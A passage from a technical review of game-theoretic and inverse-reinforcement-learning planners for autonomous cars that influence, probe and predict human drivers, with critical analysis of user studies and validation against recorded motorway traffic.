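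In one case, the added term was the negative of the human driver's squared speed, which rewarded the robot for slowing her down. The two cars started in separate lanes, and the robot moved in front of her so that she would brake. In another case, she started behind the robot in the same lane, and the reward depended on her position across the road. The robot placed itself across two lanes, and the predicted driver moved into the third.

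At a crossing, the researchers wanted the human to go first, and the robot reversed slightly. In the model, the extra distance reduces the penalty for being close to the robot as she crosses, so her preference for making progress outweighs it.

The optimisation produced these manoeuvres, but the researchers had written the aim of changing her behaviour into the robot's reward. A car with the ordinary aim of getting somewhere quickly provides better evidence that influence can arise without being specified. Sadigh and colleagues show such a car merging ahead of the human because it predicts that she will brake, whereas it merges behind her when it treats her as a moving obstacle. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that planning with her reactions was more efficient than planning around an obstacle, and the researchers then tested the manoeuvres on people in a driving simulator.

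Each of these encounters involves only one human driver. Sadigh calls this a bigger limitation than the simple simulator, because it is unclear how to formulate the problem when several people react to the robot and to one another.

### Probing a driver of unknown type

The robot that kept intruding by 2 needed a way to learn k from the driver in front of it. Sadigh and colleagues provide one in their work on information gathering. They treat her internal state, for example whether she is attentive, as an unknown θ with a few possible values, each with its own reward function. The robot keeps a *belief* b(θ), which is a probability for each value, and updates it after every action she takes:

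b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The last factor is the noisily rational model. If an attentive driver is much more likely than a distracted one to act as she did, the robot raises its estimate of the probability that she is attentive.

Updating a belief in this way requires nothing special of the robot's driving, and earlier systems did it passively, by watching. Planning ahead for what the robot might learn is much harder. The general form of the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which some of the state is hidden and an optimal plan balances learning about it against getting the task done. Computers cannot solve it exactly at this scale. The researchers' shortcut is to pay the robot directly for becoming more certain. They measure uncertainty by the *entropy* of the belief,

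entropy(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

which is zero when the robot is certain and largest when all the values of θ are equally probable. The robot's reward at each step becomes

r_R = entropy(b_t) − entropy(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

The difference between the entropies is the *information gain*, and r_goal covers the robot's own task, including avoiding collisions. The weight λ, which the researchers chose by experiment, balances the two. Since the robot doesn't yet know θ, it maximises the average of this reward over its current belief. The sensitivity formula still applies, with one best response for each type of driver.

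In the intrusion example, the robot has to provoke a reaction to learn which type of driver it faces. Suppose an attentive driver has k = 2, a distracted one has k = 0.5, and both are equally likely at the start. If both choose noisily, their speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 10 − ka and variance one half. When the robot stays in its lane, a is zero and both distributions have mean 10, so the robot can't tell the two types apart by observing their speed.

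With an intrusion of 1, the centres move to 8 and 9.5. A speed of 8 is about 9.5 times as probable from an attentive driver as from a distracted one, so observing it raises the belief that she is attentive from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.45. With an intrusion of 2, the centres are 6 and 9, and a speed of 6 makes it almost certain that she is attentive. Larger intrusions make the two kinds of driver easier to tell apart, but they are also more dangerous if she is distracted, so r_goal has to limit them.

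Knowing her type also helps the robot with its task. Without this information, its best choice is to intrude by 1.25, for an average gain of 0.78. If it knew her type, it would intrude by 2 or 0.5 accordingly and gain 1.06 on average. The information therefore adds an average of 0.28 per remaining step, so a probe is worthwhile if the total gain lost to probing is less than 0.28 times the number of remaining steps.

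In simulation, the planner chose probes that suited the situation. On a motorway, the car edged into the human's lane, or braked lightly if she was behind it. At a crossing, it crept forward. Some probes also helped the human driver. When the robot did not know whether she wanted to merge into its lane, Sadigh found that it slowed down and moved aside to make room. A driver who wanted to merge would then start to do so, which revealed her intention and let her finish sooner, although the robot's reward did not favour helping her.

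The method models a distracted driver as one who puts less weight on avoiding collisions. The known-plan assumption still applies to her, so she foresees what the robot will do but cares less about a collision. A real person looking at a phone cares about a collision but hasn't seen it coming. Both may hold their speed for the first second, so the probe can correctly classify the real person as distracted. But someone who looks up late may then brake very hard, which the model of an indifferent driver does not predict.

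Sadigh reports that the robot's ordinary reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, did not keep the car safe in some experiments. The car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle, collided with it, and at times left the road.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of the 2016 method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They argue that a robot that pursues information can take many steps that do not serve the person's actual goal, especially when several goals begin with the same actions. Watching someone mix batter, for example, reveals little about whether they are making pancakes or muffins. Their robot instead steers the person towards "critical decision points", where the candidate goals call for different next actions. For each state, they add up the disagreement between the predicted actions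 for every pair of goals, and their planner weighs reaching a state with high disagreement against progress on the task.

Ghose and colleagues report that, in a cooking task with up to 30 meals, their robot identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately than the 2016 method did. For each goal, the robot averages over a bank of plausible ways to pursue it, rather than assuming that the person maximises a reward. This allows for more varied behaviour, but the robot needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, and the person must not change goals partway through. The task also proceeds in turns, unlike motorway traffic.

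### Whether such plans use people

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) explains that a robot with a model of human reactions selects actions that will "manipulate the user" and improve its own reward. Its example is a car that merges in front of someone to slow her down. When she brakes, she serves the robot's purpose at her own expense. Sadigh defends influence, arguing that ordinary lane changes already work this way and that more assertive cars can be more efficient and in many settings safer. That defence is reasonable for a nudge that any driver might make, but weaker for a car that blocks two lanes because its designers want someone to move over.

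In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Liting Sun and three co-authors, one of whom had also worked on the 2016 planners, trace the problem to the robot's objective. Cars that merely kept out of people's way could be selfish without doing much harm, but a selfish car that can predict how people will yield starts to cut them off. Their remedy is to charge the robot for the inconvenience it causes. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

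C_R = C_self + λ_c · max( 0, C_H − C_alt )

C_self is the robot's ordinary cost, C_H is the human's cost under the robot's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in some alternative situation. The weight λ_c sets how courteous the robot is. The max penalizes the robot for making her worse off than in the alternative but gives it no reward for making her better off. Sun and her co-authors take this asymmetry from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

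What the human is entitled to depends on the alternative used for comparison, which could be a road without the robot, a robot devoted entirely to helping her, or a robot that carries on as before. In a simulation where the human wanted to turn right in front of an oncoming robot car, the first two alternatives made the robot slow down and let her go. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the robot could go first and still count as courteous.

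In other simulations, a higher λ_c made the robot leave a larger gap when it merged, or merge behind the human if she was driving a little faster. It also made the robot wait for her to pass before turning left. In another simulation, an obstacle forced the robot into the oncoming lane. With a high enough λ_c, the robot reversed to block the car behind it and keep that car out of the oncoming driver's way.

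In the intrusion example with k = 2, an intrusion of a lowers the driver's reward by 40a − 4a² compared with an empty road. A λ_c of 0.025 reduces the robot's best intrusion from 2 to 1.25, and a λ_c of 0.05 keeps it out of her lane. But the robot calculates her inconvenience from the same learned reward function that it uses to predict her. For an intrusion of 1, it calculates 36 if k is 2 and 9.75 if k is 0.5. If the learned function underestimates how much a driver minds intrusions, the robot shows her less courtesy than the designers intended.

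Sun and her co-authors also tested whether people drive courteously. On 53 lane changes held out from training, plans made with the courtesy feature came closer to the real trajectories than plans made without it. This supports adding courtesy to models of human drivers, but the simulated humans in their planning experiments minimised only their own costs. Sun's team says that λ_c is difficult to set, and that learning it from human drivers might not give the value people would want in a robot.

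The courtesy term addresses the complaint about inconvenience well, provided the model of the driver is good. It does not settle whether a robot may provoke people to study them, because a driver might object to a small probe even if, by this measure, it causes her almost no inconvenience.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

The best-response human still appears in recent work. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents almost the same pair of nested problems and lists computing time as a difficulty, because the car has to solve them while it drives.

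A planner can reduce computation by considering only a fixed set of actions. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this. It goes through the leader's candidate actions, finds the follower's best reply to each, and picks the action with the best outcome for the leader. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader. A binary setting determines which car leads, but real drivers have no such setting, and two who both consider themselves the leader will both keep going.

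*A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) points out that earlier game-theoretic planners typically assume the follower's best response is known accurately and don't allow for real drivers who deviate from it. Its overtaking planner still uses a best response, but tunes it to the most common decisions of drivers recorded on German motorways. This should improve predictions for typical drivers, but it helps less with unusual ones, for whom the car has to rely on the collision constraints.

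He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, change the human model more substantially. The human driver in their model does not know the robot's plan. She acts either as a leader, who expects the other car to yield, or as a follower, who chooses the action with the best worst-case reward because she is unsure what the other car will do. The robot maintains a belief about her role. It also predicts that, partway through its plan, she will judge from its driving whether it is leading or following and will tend to take the opposite role. If the robot approaches a crossing assertively enough, the model predicts that she will become a follower and let it through.

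This removes the known-plan assumption, and the planner also limits the probability of coming too close while it tries to persuade the driver. But the robot now needs a model of how people change their minds, and He and colleagues acknowledge that its switching probabilities may differ from the driver's own. Each time the robot replans, it also assumes that she starts with even odds on whether it is leading or following, regardless of its approach so far. He and colleagues demonstrated the planner at a simulated crossing.

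## The same robot with ideal users and with real people

In three experiments from 2016 and 2017, researchers tested a robot's behaviour on ideal users and then on people. Success with both doesn't prove that the human model is good, because people can differ considerably from it and still produce the result the researchers chose to measure.

### Slowing a driver down, moving her over, letting her go first

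The manoeuvres that Sadigh and colleagues found by optimisation worked on a simulated driver who maximised the learned reward. Ten people, eight men and two women, then drove against the same planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had a driving licence and at least two years' driving experience.

Each scenario had a control version, in which the robot had only its ordinary reward, and an experimental version, which added a term for influencing the driver. The lane-changing scenario had two experimental versions, one for sending her left and one for sending her right. The researchers measured the intended effect by comparing her driving, for example her squared speed, between the control and experimental versions.

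All the effects were in the direction the robot had planned. Sadigh reports in the doctoral thesis that drivers kept accelerating in the control runs but braked when the robot merged ahead of them. When the robot blocked two lanes, they moved towards the third. At the crossing, they went second on average in the control runs but first when the robot reversed. In every scenario, a difference this large would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring if the robot's aim had no effect.

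For the first two scenarios, Sadigh also plots a simulated driver who matches the robot's model perfectly. The real drivers' speeds changed in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver's. Sadigh attributes this to real users, who "do not act exactly as the model would predict". The thesis does not quantify the mismatch, and its statistical tests compare real drivers under one version with real drivers under another, not with the simulated driver.

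A mismatch that barely affects the measured outcome can still be dangerous. Suppose a driver is closing on the robot at 5 metres per second and brakes half a second later than the model predicts. The gap shrinks by an extra 2.5 metres, which may make the merge unsafe, but her average squared speed over the whole run hardly changes.

It is also unclear how much the learned reward contributed, because the control robot was not designed to influence the driver. A better control would have had the same aim as the tested robot but a cruder model of the driver, since almost any model of driving predicts that people brake when a car pulls in front of them.

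The reversing robot is the more interesting case because few engineers would have thought of it. In the model, the driver goes first because reversing puts the robot further away. A real driver may instead think the robot is giving way. Both explanations predict that she crosses first, so the experiment can't distinguish them, but they would differ if the robot simply started further back. The model would still predict that she is more ready to go, even though she had seen no gesture.

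### Attentive and distracted drivers

That experiment used a single learned model to represent every driver. Sadigh expected this to cause problems in general, because some people are more defensive than the learned model and others would not brake for a merging car at all. In the information-gathering study, the robot therefore had two models and had to infer which one fitted the driver it was facing.

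Sadigh and colleagues made the distracted model by adjusting the generic driver's weights by hand, without using recordings of distracted people. With their method, they could have learned a separate reward from people whose attention they had measured. The thesis leaves the automatic sorting of drivers into types to future work.

The study had one scenario for each probe the planner had found in simulation: nudging into the human's lane, braking in front of her, and creeping forward at an intersection. In each scenario, a passive robot avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the human did, while an active robot also earned reward for gaining information. The researchers ran both robots with attentive and with distracted drivers, which gave four conditions.

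With ideal users, the passive robot sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one, or the reverse, because the two behaved much alike when nothing challenged them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a similar problem in a simulation where the car does not know what speed a driver would like to reach. If the car never provokes a reaction, it infers that she wants to travel only as fast as it does. The simulated car could probe for her preferred speed and then steer drivers who wanted to exceed a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, into another lane.

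The active robot did better with ideal users in all three scenarios. When it nudged or braked, the attentive driver moved to avoid it, while the distracted driver tended to carry on and come closer. This difference, which was especially clear in the braking and intersection scenarios, let the robot estimate more accurately which driver it had met.

Sadigh and colleagues then tested eight people, six men and two women, in the same three scenarios. Each person drove in all four conditions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one condition. They asked participants to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive runs, and to play the phone game in the distracted ones. They measured the probability that the robot assigned to "attentive" during each drive.

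That probability averaged .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones. These averages combine the active and passive robots, so they don't show how well probing worked. The *interaction effect*, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other, is more relevant. If probing helps, it should raise the probability of "attentive" for attentive drivers and lower it for distracted ones. Sadigh and colleagues found this pattern (F = 1444.8), and follow-up comparisons showed that all four conditions differed from one another.

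The plots of the robot's belief over time show the same ordering for real users as for ideal ones. With attentive people, the active robot gave "attentive" a much higher probability than the passive robot did in every scenario, and with distracted people it gave "attentive" a lower probability than the passive robot did. The drivers' paths help explain this. Attentive people kept a larger distance from a car that nudged or braked in front of them, and at the intersection they tended to slow down and not cross. Distracted people stayed closer to the robot on the motorway. In the passive runs, the two groups drove much more alike.

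The robot's own driving also depended on the driver it met. When it found that a driver was distracted, it returned to its lane, or braked less than it would have in front of an attentive driver. At the intersection, it stopped and even backed up to make room for the driver. This adaptation is sensible, but it complicates any comparison between ideal and real users. A robot that replans after every step may probe a real driver differently from an ideal one, so a gap between the two belief curves could come from the person's reactions or from the change in the robot's probing.

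### How much eight drivers can establish

Active estimation did better than passive estimation with real people, as it had with ideal users. The reported statistics don't show whether the robot did worse with people than with ideal users, or by how much. Sadigh and colleagues plot the two groups' curves together, but they run statistical tests only on the real users' results and give no averages for ideal users to compare with .66 and .34.

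The robot's belief is also a weak test of its models, because it depends only on which of the two fits better. In the earlier worked example, the models predicted that a driver faced with an intrusion of 1 would have a speed of 8 if attentive and 9.5 if distracted, with a variance of one half. Suppose a real, attentive driver slows only from 10 to 8.5. One such observation raises the robot's belief that she is attentive from 50 to 68 per cent, and three raise it to 90 per cent. The robot reaches the right label even though its model overestimates her slowing by a third. The evidence would favour the wrong label only if her speed stayed above 8.75, midway between the two predictions.

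Planning a merge also requires predicting when and how hard the human driver will brake, and a correct label does not guarantee a correct prediction. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* later compared a model's driving more directly with recorded human driving, using motorway data.

With only two models, the robot also has to classify every driver as attentive or distracted. An attentive driver who holds her speed because she refuses to let the robot in would look distracted. Participants had little reason to drive like that, because the researchers had asked the attentive drivers to avoid collisions, the motive that separates the attentive model from the distracted one. The instructions therefore pushed them to drive more like the attentive model, and attentive drivers with other priorities might have been harder to recognise.

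The reported F values are hard to believe. When two conditions are compared in the same people, F is the average difference divided by its standard error, squared. The main comparison, .66 against .34, has an F of 3080.3. If each of the eight people contributed one average per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about .006, and the standard deviation of the individual differences would be only 1.6 percentage points. Eight people using a steering wheel, and playing a phone game half the time, are unlikely to have varied so little.

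A more likely explanation is that the analysis counted each time step as a separate observation. This is an inference, but it fits the fact that Sadigh and colleagues included time as a covariate. Successive moments of one drive are far from independent, especially when the outcome is a belief that the robot calculates from its previous belief. Counting them separately makes the sample look much larger than eight people. The study of influence may have a milder version of the problem. Its test of whether the robot slowed drivers down has 160 error degrees of freedom, but using one average per person and condition would have given nine.

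The effect could still be real. If probing had improved the estimate for all eight people, the probability of that happening by chance would have been under 1 per cent, even with a test that ignores the size of the improvement. But the paper gives averages and standard errors without saying how many of the eight followed the pattern. Its p-values, all below .0001, are therefore a poor guide to how often the method would succeed with other drivers.

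The researchers' instructions also helped keep each driver's attention roughly constant, as the robot's model assumed, although someone playing a phone game still looks up now and then. On a real road, a driver may put the phone down halfway through the probe, perhaps in response to it.

The study also left open whether people accept being probed, since participants who know they are in an experiment have less reason to be annoyed than commuters do. Sadigh and colleagues point out that estimating someone's state is not the robot's final goal. The journal article, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, therefore analyses how active estimation affects the robot's actual reward, and reports that it improves efficiency.

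In a later overview, Sadigh writes that the user studies suggest such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections "safely and efficiently". The two 2016 experiments only weakly support "safely", because their main outcomes were the driver's speed, position and order of crossing, and the robot's belief about the driver. Sadigh's thesis also reports that the robot's ordinary reward led to collisions in some cases.

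### When the person has to infer the robot's reward

In the driving experiments, the robot interpreted the person, but in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), the person watched the robot drive and had to infer its reward. (Sandy Huang, the first author, is not the Huang of the motorway study on US Highway 101.) The researchers wanted to help passengers anticipate what an autonomous car will do. A passenger who knows that her car prioritizes safety over speed will expect it to brake and merge behind another vehicle, while someone who has only seen it on an empty road may be frightened when it does.

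Huang and her co-authors had the car choose example drives that would teach its reward efficiently. To do so, it needed a model of how people learn from examples, and here the ideal user is a program that learns exactly as that model says. Let w be a possible set of weights for the car's reward and ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on the drives that the learner has seen. She updates her belief by

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξ_n) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξ_n | w)

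The models differ in P(ξ | w), which measures how well the weights w explain a drive ξ. An *exact* learner sets it to 1 if ξ is the best drive under w, and to 0 otherwise. It therefore permanently rules out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different drive.

Suppose, for example, that the car passes another vehicle at a distance of 2 metres, and that slightly different weights would have made it pass at 2.05 metres. The exact learner rejects those weights at once, but a person watching from above can't see the difference. To teach her, the car needs a situation where the two sets of weights produce visibly different behaviour, such as merging ahead of the other vehicle with one set and behind it with the other.

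Huang and colleagues therefore defined approximate learners. These measure the distance d between the drive they saw and the best drive under w, and they use it in one of two ways:

P(ξ | w) = 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−c·d)

The deterministic rule still eliminates weights but allows a tolerance τ. The probabilistic rule only makes distant weights less likely, at a rate set by c. The researchers combined each rule with three definitions of distance: the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, and whether the car followed the same broad strategy. The probabilistic rule with the difference in reward gives the same formula as maximum entropy IRL, the noisily rational model, but here the noise is in the observer's judgement and the driving is optimal.

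The car drew its examples from 21,216 motorway situations with three lanes and one other vehicle. It learned little from most of them because it could reach its goal without dealing with the other vehicle. In the informative ones, it had to choose whether to merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, whether to follow or pass it, or whether to speed up or change lanes when the other vehicle was close behind.

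The ideal users included the exact learner and six approximate ones. By design, each learned best from the examples chosen for it. The exact learner also learned perfectly from every other set, including a random one. It needed only one well-chosen example, because every alternative set of weights would have produced a slightly different drive in that situation. The approximate learners learned very little from the random examples.

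By testing each set of examples on all seven ideal users rather than just one, the researchers found that examples chosen for learners who compare physical paths also worked fairly well for the other learners. The success of those examples therefore depended less on whether the researchers had guessed the right model of people.

Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen for one of the models. There were six groups, including one for the exact learner, because the two versions of the strategy-based learner are identical. For each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four possible drives best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was that rating, made negative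 if the answer was wrong.

Most sets chosen for approximate learners contained more examples than the single one chosen for the exact learner, but did not help people much more. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03). The physical-distance models did best and the reward-based models worst, although the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07). This ranking is consistent with the robustness of the physical-distance examples with ideal users, and suggests that testing a robot on several different ideal users can be useful before recruiting participants.

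The best set came from the deterministic learner who compares physical paths. The researchers compared this set with the exact learner's example, and later with eight random examples they showed to another 28 people. The last two rows of the table are for sets that they later extended to cover all the car's strategies.

| Examples compared | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|
| Best approximate learner against exact learner | 0.025 |
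| Best approximate learner against random | 0.23 |
| Best approximate learner with coverage against random | 0.049 |
| Random with coverage against random | 0.159 |

The first result supports the claim that it matters how the robot models people's learning. But the researchers picked the best of five approximate sets after seeing the scores, and a standard correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.125.

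Tests with ideal users can overstate how much people gain from carefully chosen examples. Such examples worked much better than random ones for the approximate ideal users. For people, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and the example chosen for the exact learner appeared to do worse than the random set. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans* reports a similar drop in a cooking game, where a better partner model helped with real people as it had with a simulated partner, "though less strongly".

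Huang and colleagues found that the disappointing scores were partly due to which examples each person had seen. People who saw the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to conclude that it always merged ahead. They then did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. A count of examples that penalised such one-sided teaching correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised it after seeing the data.

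A designer who relied on the ideal users' results would have had no reason to check for one-sided examples. Under all seven models, a genuine example can never lower the learner's belief in the car's true weights, because those weights always explain the example perfectly. People's answers don't strictly contradict the models, since a learner's belief about the weights is not the same as their score on a new situation.

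The researchers changed the method so that, once further examples taught the ideal user little, the car added examples of strategies it had not yet shown (coverage). They tested this on 53 more people. Coverage combined with the best approximate learner beat the random examples, but coverage with randomly chosen situations did not beat them significantly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the successful comparison for the number of tests they ran. If the result holds up, the car taught people best when it combined a rough model of how they learn with a correction based on real learners' mistakes.

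## Checking the learned model against driving recorded on real roads

Participants in simulator studies like those of 2016 see the road from above. They are in no danger and feel no braking or swerving. The car ahead doesn't grow larger in their view as they approach it, so they lack a cue that drivers use to judge how soon they will hit something.

For these reasons, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink argue in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that such studies give very limited evidence of how a planner will cope with real traffic. A more realistic simulator would help, they write, but it is expensive and people still drive differently in it. Testing an unproven planner in a real car could endanger the people around it. As an intermediate step, they propose leaving the robot out and comparing the driver model with recordings of normal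 traffic. They prefer recordings from drones or fixed cameras, because drivers who know they are being recorded may drive differently.

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) points out that cameras recording real traffic capture only positions, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations from those positions. The recordings also contain no robot car, so they can't show how people respond to one that nudges them.

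### One agent for each lane change

Siebinga and his co-authors used highD, a collection of 60 drone recordings from six places on German motorways. Each recording covers about 416 metres of road, and a vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds. They left out three recordings that included a merging lane, then extracted all 5,581 vehicles that made a single lane change to the left in the other 57.

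The researchers treated each lane change as a different driver's and learned a separate set of weights from it, using the 2016 model's four features and the same local approximation. The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes. Each of the other 3,279 produced an agent, an ideal user that maximises the reward learned from one recorded person. The researchers placed each agent in the scene its weights were learned from, at the recorded driver's starting position, and let it drive for as long as the recording lasted.

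| What the agent did | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the recorded drivers crashed or left the road, but about 42 per cent of their agents did. The 40.2 per cent covers only lane changes that ended safely, because cases where an agent changed lane and then hit something are counted as collisions. If the failed fits are included in the total, the model reproduced 24 per cent of the original 5,581 lane changes.

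Every driver in the sample changed lane, so a program that always moved left would have scored 100 per cent. The study therefore measures how often the model misses a lane change, but not how often it would predict one when the driver stayed in lane.

### Which manoeuvre, and how it is made

Researchers often score a driver model by its average distance from the recorded path. Siebinga and his co-authors warn that this can hide the worst errors, because an agent that hits a car in the next lane may be only a short distance from where the real driver was. They first check whether the agent makes the same manoeuvre as the person (its *tactical* behaviour). They look at how the agent carries out the manoeuvre (its *operational* behaviour) only if it is one that drivers in the data make.

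For the second step they used two measures from research on human driving:

time gap = distance to the car ahead / own speed

time to collision = distance to the car ahead / closing speed

A driver who is 30 metres behind another car and travelling at 30 metres per second has a time gap of one second. If the car ahead is travelling at 25 metres per second, the time to collision is six seconds. If both travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so researchers usually work with its inverse, which is zero in that case.

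When changing lane, the recorded drivers had an average time gap of 1.05 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for the agents. The average inverse time to collision was 0.19 per second for the drivers and 0.47 for the agents, or collisions about five and two seconds away. Even the agents that chose the right manoeuvre therefore tended to make it late. Both differences were statistically significant over roughly 1,076 pairs but modest relative to the spread (Cohen's d of 0.23 for time gap and 0.30 for inverse time to collision). A minority of agents that changed lane extremely late may account for much of the difference in the averages.

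The agents that stayed in lane also drove unlike people. Because the lane-change recordings contained no plain car following, the researchers compared these agents with 55 examples of it from elsewhere in highD. People drifted back and forth around a preferred distance from the car ahead, while most agents closed in as if about to overtake and then tailgated it.

### Why the agents crashed

Siebinga and his co-authors watched a random selection of the agents and traced many of the collisions to the feature for closeness to other cars. The feature is a bump of fixed size around each vehicle, and IRL can change only its weight. A driver who moves into a busy left lane enters the bump around a car already there. IRL can fit this only by giving closeness a low weight, as if the driver didn't much mind being near other cars.

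The agent then drives with that low weight. Entering the left lane still lowers its score, so it stays in its lane and catches up with the slower vehicle in front. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closeness penalty can never exceed 0.5 points with the learned weight, while braking would lose 0.8 points through reduced speed. Driving into the vehicle ahead then scores better than slowing down. The recorded driver changed lane to avoid that vehicle, but the model learned from her manoeuvre that collisions carry only a small penalty.

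The feature also does not account for whether a gap is closing. Two cars 20 metres apart incur the same penalty whether they travel at equal speeds or the one behind is 10 metres per second faster and will hit the other in two seconds. Siebinga and his co-authors recommend replacing distance with a measure such as time to collision. They expect more recordings per driver to help only slightly, because extra data would improve the weights but not the features.

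The model could not explain other lane changes because their benefit came well after the agent's planning horizon ended. For example, a driver may join a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck far ahead. She loses speed at first and gains only once she has passed the truck.

### An easy test with a very short horizon

The test favoured the model in two ways. Each agent was given the exact future path of every vehicle around it, which no real driver has, and it drove in the same scene from which its weights were learned. Siebinga and his co-authors call this a best-case scenario. Since the model crashed this often even under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to predict drivers who were not in its training data.

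The short planning horizon, however, severely limited the agents. The researchers kept the five steps of earlier work but set each step to one frame of the recordings, which run at 25 frames per second. The agents therefore planned only a fifth of a second ahead. At the average speed in the data, a car covers about six metres in that time. The researchers also capped sideways acceleration at 1.63 metres per second squared, so an agent driving straight could move sideways by only about 3 centimetres within its horizon. It could respond to whether those first few centimetres raised or lowered its reward, but could not compare the left lane with the right one.

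*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) applies IRL to 47 people playing a motorway driving game and considers horizons from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The shortest is twelve times the agents' horizon of 0.2 seconds. The game is a laboratory task, so it doesn't show how far ahead drivers plan on real roads, but such a short horizon is hard to justify for a manoeuvre that takes several seconds.

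Other choices may have added to the errors. The researchers chose the shape of the features by trying combinations on only the first 15 lane changes. When learning the weights, they assumed that drivers control their speed directly, but when replaying the scenes, they made the agents control acceleration. They also allowed forward acceleration of up to 20 metres per second squared, the highest value in the data. That is about twice the acceleration of a falling object and far beyond what an ordinary car can manage. An agent whose target is the driver's top recorded speed, and which can reach it almost at once, may come up behind slower traffic in a way no person could.

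The study therefore shows convincingly that this replica predicts lane changes badly, but it can't separate the effect of the features from that of the horizon. Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the features and leave longer horizons to future work. Their explanation of the collisions is persuasive. However, an agent with the same weights and a five-second horizon might still have changed lanes in time, because it could have weighed a short time near another car against a long time stuck behind a truck.

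The result also applies only indirectly to the merging robot. That robot has to predict whether the driver behind it will brake, but the recorded drivers were the ones moving over. The closest match in the 2016 work is the robot that blocks two lanes, predicting that a person will move into the third.

Siebinga and his co-authors found that their model predicted poorly, but they did not run a controller with it, so they did not test whether plans built on it would fail. Poor predictions do not necessarily lead to failed plans. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found that a human model's resemblance to recorded behaviour did not consistently predict how useful it was for training a robot.

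### IRL models that came closer to recorded driving

Huang and colleagues' study of driving on US Highway 101 suggests that the replica's failure is not typical of IRL. Their model uses a five-second horizon and chooses among complete candidate trajectories, including completed lane changes to either side. It measures the risk from the cars in front and behind by time instead of distance. The researchers also fixed the weight on collisions at a large negative value because this worked better than learning it. As a result, data from drivers who accept small gaps can't reduce the model's penalty for crashing.

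They tested the model on 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane, in scenes not used to fit it. For each scene, they took the three most likely trajectories under the model and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position after five seconds.

| Model | Average error after 5 seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
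| Standard car-following and lane-changing formulas | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The comparison somewhat favours IRL because the learned models were allowed three predictions, while the formulas and the constant-speed model were allowed one each. Three predictions can also include both staying in lane and changing lanes, so a small error doesn't prove that the model ranked the right manoeuvre first. The personal weights had a further advantage because each vehicle drove past the cameras only once, so its training and test scenes came from the same drive.

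Like the German agents, Huang's modelled drivers relied on the recorded future paths of the vehicles around them, although those vehicles braked if the modelled driver got in their way. When the researchers replaced the recorded paths with forecasts, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres with personal weights and from 2.68 to 2.72 metres with shared ones, so knowing the future paths improved the results only slightly. The choice of features had a larger effect. Without the feature for slowing other drivers down, the error with shared weights rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, a larger increase than the one from using shared weights instead of personal ones.

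Ramp merging calls for a prediction of whether a driver will yield or pass, which a local fit to her recorded path does not supply. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by learning the decision and the path separately:

P(path) = P(yield) · P(path | yield) + P(pass) · P(path | pass)

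Each decision has its own weights for the path, because a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort than one who pushes ahead. The researchers learn these weights with the same local approximation as the 2016 model, which is easier to justify here because each fit covers only one manoeuvre. A second round of IRL then learns how drivers choose between the two decisions. It uses the lowest cost that the driver could achieve under each decision and an angle that describes how the two cars pass one another.

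Sun and his co-authors trained the model on 80 recorded trajectories and tested it on 54 others from American motorway ramps. They report that it accurately predicted the decisions and the paths. The prediction takes the other vehicle's future plan as given, so it still assumes the driver anticipates that plan correctly.

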